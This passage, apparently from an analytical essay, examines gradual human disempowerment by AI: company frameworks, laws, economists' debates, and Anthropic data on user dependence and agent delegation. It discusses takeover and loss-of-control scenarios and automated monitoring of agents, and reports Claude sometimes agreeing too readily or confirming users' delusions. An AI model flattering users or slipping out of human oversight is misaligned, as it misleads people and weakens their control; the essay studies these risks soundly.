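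OpenAI acted on this reasoning in April 2025, when it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The 2023 version had tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its Critical threshold for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The revised framework lists persuasion as neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category.

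OpenAI's reasons were that the category did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that it believed many of the challenges required solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In the same announcement, OpenAI explained how it would handle persuasion instead. Its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse such as covert influence operations. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that sets technical standards for recording where media came from, and supports the provenance laws in Florida and California.

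So although OpenAI appealed to society-wide solutions, it kept most of the work in the company. The exceptions, C2PA and the provenance laws, address only part of the problem. Provenance records can show that a video is synthetic, but they do little about a chatbot that changes people's minds in conversation, because its users already know they are talking to a machine.

The decision divided outside experts, whose reactions Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected for *Fortune* in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, said that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion might be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or those living in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded a service for detecting manipulated media, thought OpenAI was wrong to downgrade the risk while language models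 were becoming more persuasive.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, worried about companies that give a risk lower priority just as their systems begin to approach it. OpenAI's own ratings lend some support to her concern. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o Low in three categories but Medium for persuasion, and Medium was the highest rating at which its old framework allowed a model to be released. The ratings do not show that OpenAI dropped the persuasion category because GPT-4o had come close to the limit.

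An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change to Goldman and Kahn. He said that developers find persuasion hard to test before release, and that it is a vaguer and more ambivalent danger than a weapon or a cyberattack. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. Persuasion can also do good, since researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories they believed.

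The most detailed criticism came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that society has to respond to many forms of persuasion, but thinks OpenAI is still responsible for its own part. He argues that no public response could cope with a system that can convince almost anyone of anything, and that the purpose of a preparedness framework is to track dangers long before they arrive.

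Mowshowitz sees some sense in OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because people can often deal with a slower harm after it starts. He thinks persuasion is different, since people whom a system has persuaded may not want to undo its influence. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar but broader claim, that when people lose influence, their means of regaining it also weaken. But Mowshowitz describes a system far more persuasive than GPT-4o, and he does not show that one is near. If no such system arrives, ordinary remedies such as rival campaigns and a free press may be enough.

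Even if the argument from focus justified removing persuasion from the Tracked Categories, it did not justify leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories. A Research Category cannot block a release, so including persuasion there would not have weakened the framework, and the category suits a danger that is still vague and hard to test.

After OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Shyam Krishna, who researches AI policy at RAND Europe, suggested that the company might now be treating it as a societal and regulatory issue. At the time, some Members of the European Parliament were complaining that the draft code of practice for the EU AI Act had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code, published that July, requires developers who sign it to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI included the risk in its Frontier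 Governance Framework in May 2026.

People who think governments should handle such risks can fairly cite this sequence, because the public rule did what voluntary policy had stopped doing. But the EU addressed the risk by requiring developers to manage it, so developers still have to do the work. OpenAI's response so far is thin, since it has no tiers for manipulation and relies mostly on monitoring.

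### Ball's silent consensus

OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* is an essay Ball adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October 2026. He also published it in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and he writes for himself, not for the company.

Ball asks readers to imagine a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture better than people can, even with AI's help. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners will have a powerful incentive to hand control to the AI systems. When this happens across the world economy, people give up their primacy even though no AI rebels and no owner wants that outcome. Each decision to delegate can make sense on its own, and the outcome would follow even if researchers had largely solved AI alignment. Kulveit and colleagues give a very similar account.

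The "silent consensus" is the belief that such an outcome is inevitable, or at least that nobody can describe a realistic alternative. Ball says that people in the industry mostly leave this belief unspoken, and that some think the outcome good while others are resigned to it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI laboratory told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed. This is only one conversation, and Amodei has flatly rejected the idea for himself, so it is unclear how common the view is.

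Ball rejects the outcome, but he considers the popular objection that AI is a mere tool without genuine understanding complacent, because AI systems are already making progress on problems that people had failed to solve for decades. He bases the human claim on history instead, because people built civilisation and are stewards of what they inherited. He adds that people don't lose their standing as citizens when a neighbour has better judgment, and he sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that.

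He also answers the objection that humanity does not control the world today because nobody is in overall charge. He agrees that no collective "we" decides what happens, but points out that human beings are still the main actors on Earth and could lose this position without ever having had central control.

His remedy is less clear. The fullest description comes from The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the lecture in a Harvard student publication. On this account, Ball wants developers to stop building the kinds of AI that would lead to the outcome, and wants clearer limits on what AI systems may do. Governments would reach agreements with companies and offer them incentives. He prefers this to direct regulation because a ban might drive the work underground, as the war on drugs did with the drug trade. The publication also reports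 that he would restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry, compromising liberal principles to some extent. He hopes that AI will help the rest of society to ask "new and bolder questions".

Parts of this fit poorly with the principles Ball set out in August. He wanted collective action to be as narrow and modest as possible, and laws that empower individuals and small organisations instead of centralising power. He might reconcile the two by restricting only a few of the most dangerous systems, since he accepts that a small category of risks requires collective action. The Harvard Salient's objection would still apply to that category. If the public pays a handful of companies to keep the knowledge and behave well, it depends on whoever runs those companies.

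In his August principles and public statements, Ball assigns responsibility to governments and new institutions and says little about company frameworks. In September he called for an end to the race to develop AI. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to act as partners, concentrating on alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work inside), security and monitoring, with a larger role for diplomacy. One of his August principles is that when an AI system takes a high-stakes action affecting bystanders' physical wellbeing or property, others should be able to trace it to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation.

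These proposals suit powerful autonomous systems better than they suit the loan example. A bank could be responsible for every loan its software approved and still have no employee able to judge a loan application. Limits on the most capable AI would not affect a modest model that reads payslips, and the scenario Ball describes consists largely of ordinary commercial decisions like loan approvals.

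Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that anyone has a workable remedy. He finds the proposed alternatives to handing control to AI either worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows that avoids both faults is not to build superintelligent AI. He thinks most AI companies understand that people do not want a handover, but offer only vague talk of democracy. His argument applies to governments as much as to companies, because a government that takes responsibility for structural risks still needs a plan.

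### What laws and official agreements cover

Governments have begun to regulate frontier AI, but most of the new rules use definitions of harm that resemble the developers' own.

| Law or agreement | Harm it covers | Could it reach slow, aggregate harm? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident of a listed kind | No |
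| New York's RAISE Act | Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, by a listed route | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks, plus others that the developer must look for | Yes, if the developer identifies it |
| White House accord | Commitments on how companies check themselves | Only if a company chooses |
| EU data protection law | Decisions about a person that software makes alone | In part, one decision at a time |

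California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must arise from "a single incident" in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

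Gradual disempowerment falls outside this definition because it involves no single incident and because the conduct is lawful. Even if legislators deleted the words "a single incident", a bank that replaced its loan officers with AI would still not have done anything the definition lists. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but a slow change in lending would involve no such incident.

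New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It covered harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, a higher figure than California's, or $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. Wages lost when AI replaces workers would not have counted, even if they fit the wording about money, because the harm had to come through a mass-casualty weapon, or through a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026. Mowshowitz, in *AI #170*, describes it as a variation on the California and New York laws that adds audits by third parties. Auditors can check whether a company has followed its framework, but this does not help with harms the framework leaves out.

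The EU's rules are broader. The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products built on those models. The definition does not require a single incident or a criminal act.

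Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for others, and the code's examples include risks to economic security, risks to democratic processes and concentration of power. When they judge whether a risk is systemic, they may consider whether it grows with the number of users, compounds, or can be reversed. Growing reliance on AI in lending, welfare and policing could qualify on all three points.

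However, the developer makes the first judgement, and the risk must still be specific to the models' capabilities. A developer could argue that the fall in human review comes from banks' decisions, not its own model, which is the argument from control again. The code therefore lets regulators raise the question but does not oblige any developer to treat gradual disempowerment as a systemic risk.

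The White House accord of September 2026 depends even more on what companies choose to do. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that President Trump signed it with the heads of six companies. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. A company could ask its auditor to look at customers' reliance on AI, but an auditor who works for one company sees only that company's models, not total reliance across the industry.

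According to Mowshowitz, in May the White House indefinitely postponed a more ambitious federal measure, a planned executive order on AI, after the investor David Sacks and others intervened. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that Amodei has now set out five things that AI legislation should contain. As described in the previous section, these concern how companies develop and test models, not how far the rest of society relies on them.

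Rules about how AI is used come closer to addressing the problem than rules about models. Since 2018 EU data protection law has given people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that software makes alone. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The EU AI Act will add a duty of human oversight for systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The National Law Review (2026) reported in July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the Act's first duties for high-risk systems to December 2027.

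These rules apply to a bank whichever model it uses, so nobody has to decide which of the forty releases was responsible. But individuals have to invoke the right to human review themselves, and most may never do so. If 3% of applicants asked for a person to look at their case, software could still decide the other 97%. A duty of oversight would go further, provided the people who carry it out have the time and skill to disagree with the system.

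### Measures on jobs and public readiness

Governments have more experience with labour displacement than with other structural harms, and more established tools for addressing it, but official measures aimed specifically at AI mostly collect information. In March 2025 New York State began asking employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether automation, including AI, was a cause. In November 2025 US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026) reported in October that a New York State commission was studying AI's effects on the workforce. Ordinary unemployment insurance and retraining schemes also help people who lose their jobs to AI, but they do not keep institutions dependent on human work.

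The World Internet Conference used public information on 22 indicators to assess how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks as of August 2026. It found that most were relatively strong on institutions and organisation but weaker on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The Conference also put structural risks and effects on how people think in a separate category, and observed that these effects are slowly accumulating in employment and education. It recommended sustained monitoring and early adjustment for such harms.

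Incident reports are of little use for that purpose. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event that causes harm such as injury, disruption of infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property, and most structural change involves no such event. New York's layoff notices are similarly limited because they record only dismissals large enough to require notice. A bank that replaced its loan officers with AI as they retired would never have to file one.

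## The view that gradual disempowerment is unlikely or poorly defined

If human influence isn't going to erode, neither developers nor governments need to prevent it. Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues expect people to keep their influence because they will own the machines, elect the government or have AI systems working on their behalf. Others think that nobody can test the thesis until someone defines influence, or that the thesis leaves out how hard people would resist losing it.

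Tom Davidson, who has also studied how AI might help small groups seize power, raises several of these objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes based on a couple of days with the paper. Kulveit and a co-author replied in the comments. Davidson thinks the story is convincing only when it depends on misaligned AI, meaning systems that do not pursue what people want from them, or ends with a few people holding power. He guesses that everyone losing influence even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either of those outcomes.

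### Owning capital and voting

Davidson accepts that wages would disappear if AI did all the work, but argues that people would still receive the income because by default they own the factories, data centres and software that earn it. If AI systems receive no pay, all the income goes to human owners. If they are paid, competition may push their wages down to the cost of running them, because developers can copy them so quickly. If they still earned a lot, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. Owners would not need financial skill, because an AI system could invest for them.

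This argument applies only to people who own assets, and Davidson expects them to be a small fraction of humanity. The dispute is therefore partly about who has to lose influence for the thesis to count as true. If 1% of people owned nearly everything, humans would still run the economy, but a former loan officer with no shares would have about as little say in it as if machines ran it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts something similar, with AI that replaces labour entrenching existing powers and weakening society's incentives to care about people.

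The owners might also fall behind, as Duvenaud's landed aristocrats did. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge explains that factories earned more than land and could expand much further. Suppose all existing assets are worth $100, and AI leads to new ones worth $900 that belong to other people or to AI-run companies. The original owners' share would fall from everything to a tenth, even though their assets kept their value. They could avoid this by buying into the new industries early, if the law let them. A commenter on Davidson's post noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since filed a share prospectus, so that barrier may be falling. Even where it remains, it mostly favours other human investors, which again concentrates ownership.

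Kulveit replies that owners rely on the state to enforce their claims. Workers do too, but they can still earn a wage if their savings vanish, unlike people who live only on dividends or government payments. He also doubts that nominal ownership amounts to control. For example, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them.

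*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form for AI agents and considers the worry that such companies could come to control much of the economy. It answers that people "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". That is probably right about the law, but it leaves open whether governments would keep responding to voters they no longer needed.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that they would not, and claims that most citizens of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia, where citizens have long had free health care and plentiful state jobs but no elected national parliament. The Saudi example supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment, because it suggests that a government with its own income can keep people comfortable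 without giving them a say in how they are governed.

### Advice from AI systems that serve their users

Davidson also thinks people would have plenty of warning. He says only dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies. If alignment works, each could ask a truthful and extremely capable AI assistant where current policy was heading. Leaders who learned they were about to lose control would have a strong reason to agree on limits. Gradual disempowerment would also give them more time to respond than a coup would, so he suggests postponing much of the work on it until people understand the problem better.

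He expects leaders to manage this because they deal with one another repeatedly. In the earlier example, each of the two lenders earned 10 if both kept human review and 7 if both dropped it, while a lender that dropped it alone earned 14. If they compete every year, and each will drop review for good once the other does, then dropping it first gains a lender 4 this year and loses it 3 in every later year. If a lender values each year's profit at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, the later losses are worth 3*d*/(1 − *d*). Dropping review first therefore doesn't pay if *d* is at least 4/7, or about 0.57, and most firms value next year's profit more highly than that.

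The deal holds only if each side can see what the other does and expects the competition to continue. A state that hoped to win an AI race outright might not fear later punishment. Davidson himself raises the monitoring problem while trying to make the best case for the thesis. Two countries might want their AI systems to verify each other's promises, but neither would let the other's system inspect its data until it had verified that system. Kulveit's co-author adds that even willing parties have to agree on how to split the gains from cooperating. He also thinks some leaders would knowingly let their AI take over after a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then, which would put pressure on everyone else.

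Kulveit's main objection is that calling a system "aligned" doesn't specify whom it serves. If a government's AI systems faithfully served the state as an institution, officials might do little more than approve what the systems propose. If the systems served the president personally, a republic would be turning into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that. Davidson asked in reply why officials would not see the change coming and adjust the systems' goals. Kulveit thinks this overestimates the people at the top, because they often serve their institutions more than they direct them.

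The loan example partly supports Kulveit. The bank's AI and the applicant's assistant can each be perfectly faithful to the party it serves, yet the loan officer who used to bend a bad rule is gone. An assistant could help the applicant write a better appeal, but the bank could afford a stronger system, and thousands of applicants with separate assistants would still have to organise. Aligned AI would therefore best preserve people's influence where they had roughly equal access to it and some institution was obliged to listen to them.

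Davidson tried to defend the gradual disempowerment thesis by imagining that customers prefer flattery and that companies stop selling truthful AI on certain subjects because it makes them look bad. Companies might eventually deceive themselves too. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted that the danger was large. He argued that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that this truthfulness may carry over to questions they can't check.

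### Work that still needs people

People might also keep their influence because machines cannot do everything. Suppose a bank's software prepares 10,000 loan files a day, but the law requires an officer to sign each one, and the bank's officers can sign only 500 a day. More software would not let the bank approve more loans, so the officers could bargain for high pay.

Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which growth can do without. He models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Workers need not become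 poorer for this to happen, since output could grow much faster than wages.

Human influence depends more on the kind of work that remains than on the amount. People might keep jobs as musicians, priests and waiters because customers like human company. They would earn wages, but the economy would keep growing even if they went on strike. Restrepo assumes that AI can do all other work, so sceptics can fairly reply that some bottlenecks, especially legal ones, may last for generations.

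In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, another economist, Brian Albrecht, wants to derive a zero labour share of output from the supply and demand for capital instead of assuming it. If machines are poor substitutes for workers, each additional machine earns less and makes workers scarcer relative to machines, so labour's share can rise as capital accumulates. It falls towards zero only if machines remain good substitutes however many there are.

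In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, published in February 2026, Kulveit criticises work by Daron Acemoglu and Philip Trammell. He thinks economists often build their conclusions into their assumptions, because they usually take property rights and consumers' preferences as given. He compares people dealing with much more capable systems to a five-year-old whose parents can change what she wants just by explaining the consequences.

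Like Duvenaud, he doubts that comparative advantage would protect workers, but for a different reason. The principle works between people because a person can do only one job at a time, but the owner of an AI system can start another copy. The principle could then remain true even if the price of human work fell to one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, which in the United States would be less than a tenth of a cent an hour.

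Kulveit calculates that an economic forecast resting on ten assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, has only a 0.6% chance of holding. This is valid only if the assumptions are independent and one error overturns the result. The same reasoning would also count against gradual disempowerment, which depends on its own assumptions about technology, ownership and politics.

Still, a lack of support in economics journals would be weak evidence against the thesis. An economist who commented on the essay largely agreed with Kulveit, saying that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and that papers on transformative AI are very hard to publish.

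### Defining and measuring influence

Political scientists define power in several ways. Robert Dahl (1957) defined it as getting people to do what they would not otherwise do. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962) added the power to keep options from being considered, and Steven Lukes (1974) added the power to shape what people want. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) builds the first two into a mathematical model of a person who takes advice from an AI system. The degree to which the person complies corresponds to Dahl's definition, and the shrinking range of outcomes the person can guarantee corresponds to Bachrach and Baratz's. The model does not include the power to shape what people want.

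If AI-driven culture shapes what people want, they will report no grievance, and a survey would find them content. A sceptic can complain that almost no evidence could count against the gradual disempowerment thesis, because rising living standards are compatible with relative disempowerment and citizens may be satisfied only because AI has changed what they want.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives a definition of influence that is easier to check: people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. An auditor could test parts of this by asking how many rejected applicants win their appeals, or how long a bank would need to replace its software. The definition still requires judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, and it doesn't settle how influence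 should be shared among people.

Any measure also has to separate the power AI gains from the power people lose. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* argues that showing AI systems could seize vast power does not show that humans would lose theirs. The paper is about sudden takeovers and sets the gradual route aside, but the same applies to slow change. A patient whose doctor uses AI may understand more about her illness and have more say in her treatment, even though software now influences the diagnosis. Davidson goes further and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, since people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

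The lack of a measure of disempowerment is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities on either side, but a weaker reason to dismiss the thesis, because people can lose something that is difficult to measure. Kulveit and colleagues would have a stronger case if they stated in advance which results would change their minds.

### Resistance and the "social singularity"

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios leave out society's response. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' thesis and Kasirzadeh's account of smaller harms that accumulate until a shock causes collapse. He credits both with bringing the economy, politics and culture into the study of AI risk, but thinks they still treat technology as the main force in history. In both, each change makes the next one worse, and neither allows for people noticing a harm and pushing back.

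Jedlička gives several reasons to expect such feedback. People act on what they believe is happening, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. They also organise, as when English textile workers smashed looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries will also respond differently, since the EU, China and the United States have very different institutions. Even close relationships with AI could divide people, if some grow attached to artificial companions and others resent systems that seem to limit their freedom. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", including people whose jobs depend on the AI industry, opposing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence.

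He uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's response to the prospect of transformative AI becomes strong enough to redirect AI itself. This could happen before transformative AI exists. A forecast that AI will take over might prove false because it leads people to prevent the takeover.

Jedlička's criticism of the idea of a smooth, unopposed slide into disempowerment is largely convincing. It also casts doubt on the claim that disempowerment would be global, because people in one region might keep their influence and set an example for others. But he acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt and expect governments to contain it with AI-enhanced security forces. They discuss this only briefly, as he says, but it is a reason resistance might fail.

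His examples also fit the reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues. By his own account, the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and factories kept the machines. The Writers Guild won limits on AI because studios needed scripts. Both outcomes depended on whether anyone needed the people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that source of leverage to disappear. The idea of a social singularity is most useful while people still have that leverage, because those who act on a forecast can strike or vote while employers and governments depend on them.

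The objection is weaker against Kasirzadeh's argument, because a conflict between loyalists and radicals could itself wear down society's resilience. Resistance might stop the harms from building up, or it might become the shock that a weakened society cannot absorb.

Jedlička accepts that some paths may lead to disempowerment, and that governments might suppress a revolt and entrench the existing order permanently. He offers no way to estimate how likely each path is, so he gives good reasons to consider more scenarios, but not to assign disempowerment a particular low probability.

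### Whether a permanent loss needs a decisive step

A sceptic can accept a long decline and still doubt that it would become permanent without a coup, a war or some other deliberate act. Jedlička makes a different argument, since he expects sudden upheavals that could stop the decline as easily as complete it. A commenter on Davidson's post raises the objection by rejecting the comparison between humanity and kings who became figureheads. English kings lost power partly by force, when Parliament's side executed Charles I and its successors overthrew James II. After the French had executed Louis XVI, British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen the alternative. On this view, the equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and others then surrendering, which is close to the traditional story of an AI takeover.

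Other explanations describe a more gradual decline of kings. Another commenter argues that lords tolerated a king because they needed someone to settle their disputes, and that this justification disappeared as kings came closer to absolute power. The first commenter also accepts that some aristocrats read Voltaire and were sincerely persuaded to give up power. He is less worried about AI persuading people to give up theirs. He thinks that even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1% of AI-generated content, their content might be just as engaging as the other 99%, so people could still choose it.

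The objection is strongest against the claim that disempowerment would be permanent. A country that had lost the ability to assess loans could train new loan officers within a few years, if it still had the power to require this. The loss would last indefinitely only if something kept blocking every attempt to reverse it. That would probably require control of force, or property rights for AI systems that no legislature could revoke.

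However, a government could reach that point without a sudden or hostile act, by automating its police and army one unit at a time to save money or keep up with a rival. No single purchase would make a successful revolt impossible. Davidson's advice to wait is riskiest for the police and army, because a government could undo a bad lending policy far more easily than it could retake control of an automated army.

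### Observations that would favour each side

| Question | More likely if the thesis is right | More likely if the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when labour's share of income falls? | Governments respond less to ordinary voters | Voters win higher taxes on capital or wider ownership of it |
| Can institutions take back delegated decisions? | They try and fail, or stop trying because of the cost | They do so routinely after errors or protests |
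| What work remains for people? | Work the economy could do without | Work that holds up production when people strike |
| How does AI advise people about AI? | Users get flattery and few unwelcome warnings | Users get accurate warnings and act on them |
| How do countries differ? | Those that keep people in charge fall behind and give in | Several keep people in charge and remain prosperous |
| Who controls force? | Automated units replace people who could refuse orders | People who can refuse orders remain indispensable |

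Reversals would probably be the most informative of these in the near term. A bank that rehired its loan officers after a run of bad decisions would show that going back was still practical. One reversal would prove little, but if most attempts succeeded even where AI had done the work for years, Kulveit and colleagues would have to explain why the same would not happen elsewhere. A falling labour share is harder to interpret, because AI may not be its main cause and Davidson and Kulveit both expect it.

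## Evidence on delegation, jobs and dependence so far

Most of the evidence that could settle this dispute does not exist yet, because few institutions have replaced enough people with AI to show whether they will keep serving people. Researchers have begun to measure changes that would probably come earlier. They have studied how people rely on chatbots for personal decisions, how much work firms delegate to AI, and whether employers still hire beginners.

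### Dependence in conversations with Claude

The most detailed evidence on dependence is in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The others, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, were among Kulveit's co-authors.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person holds false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each outcome, from none to severe. They also looked for signs that one of these outcomes had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message Claude had written.

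| Category | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

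A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case rated severe still counts as agreement. Such errors matter a lot because severe cases are so rare. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

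At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use.

Users had usually asked for the responses they got, and they seldom pushed back. Claude's most common fault in the reality category was agreeing too readily with what people already believed; it invented things less often. Users gave conversations with disempowering potential more thumbs-up ratings than average, but approval fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values. This lends some support to the premise Davidson tried out, that customers prefer flattery.

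The researchers then tested a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would like them and is used in training Claude. They gave Claude 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and picked the answers that the preference model scored highest. This changed the rate of disempowering answers very little. Training with such a model did not seem to encourage Claude to foster dependence, but it did not reliably discourage it either.

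To study the trend, the researchers needed older data than Anthropic normally keeps, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics cannot explain the whole increase. Signs of actual harm increased in the summer and declined towards the end of the period.

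Anthropic had released two new models shortly before the sharp increase, but the researchers do not attribute the trend to any one cause. People who rate conversations are not typical users. As models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people complain about those mistakes, so personal conversations may make up a larger share of rated conversations even if nothing else changes.

Situational disempowerment also differs from a loss of influence. A user who follows bad advice about her marriage keeps her vote and her job, while a loan officer who loses his job to software does not appear in these figures if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. The definition also excludes most loss of skill. The researchers compare this to losing the ability to navigate by the stars because of satellite navigation, which they do not consider disempowering. By that reasoning, a bank whose staff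 had forgotten how to assess a loan might not count either, even though it would depend almost completely on the software.

The researchers agree that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. They suggest the two could be linked through work. If people who defer heavily to AI produce more than others, firms will prefer them, and more of the economy's output will reflect values that nobody fully holds. The study does not test this, because it examines each conversation separately and cannot follow users over time.

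### Delegation inside Anthropic

The clearest figures on delegation come from Anthropic's own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the R&D Automation Index, which the company introduced in September 2026. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI, a research institute, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, with no person in the loop. One level below full autonomy, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

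Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A constant bias would not by itself produce a rise from under 1% to 26%, though one that grew over time might account for part of it, for example if agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools) left fuller records of their work than people did.

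The index is good evidence of who does the work, but much weaker evidence of who decides what the work is for. A researcher who gives Claude a general instruction and rejects wrong results still has a good deal of influence over the work. That influence depends on having time to check, and Anthropic's other figures suggest that time is short. About 30,000 agents were running on its most-used internal platform at any moment in August. Automated monitors check every action, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Only about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, go to a person. Employees also supervise agents directly, so people review more than these 50 cases, but automated systems now do most of the reviewing.

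iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a study of Anthropic's own workforce that the company published in October. The study drew on personnel data, usage statistics, surveys, calendars, internal messages and 17 interviews. In March 2026 the agents' combined working hours exceeded the employees' for the first time. By August the agents that employees directed were running for six times as many hours as the employees worked. The agents' hours are time spent computing and using tools, so they do not show that the agents did six times as much useful work. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week.

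Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

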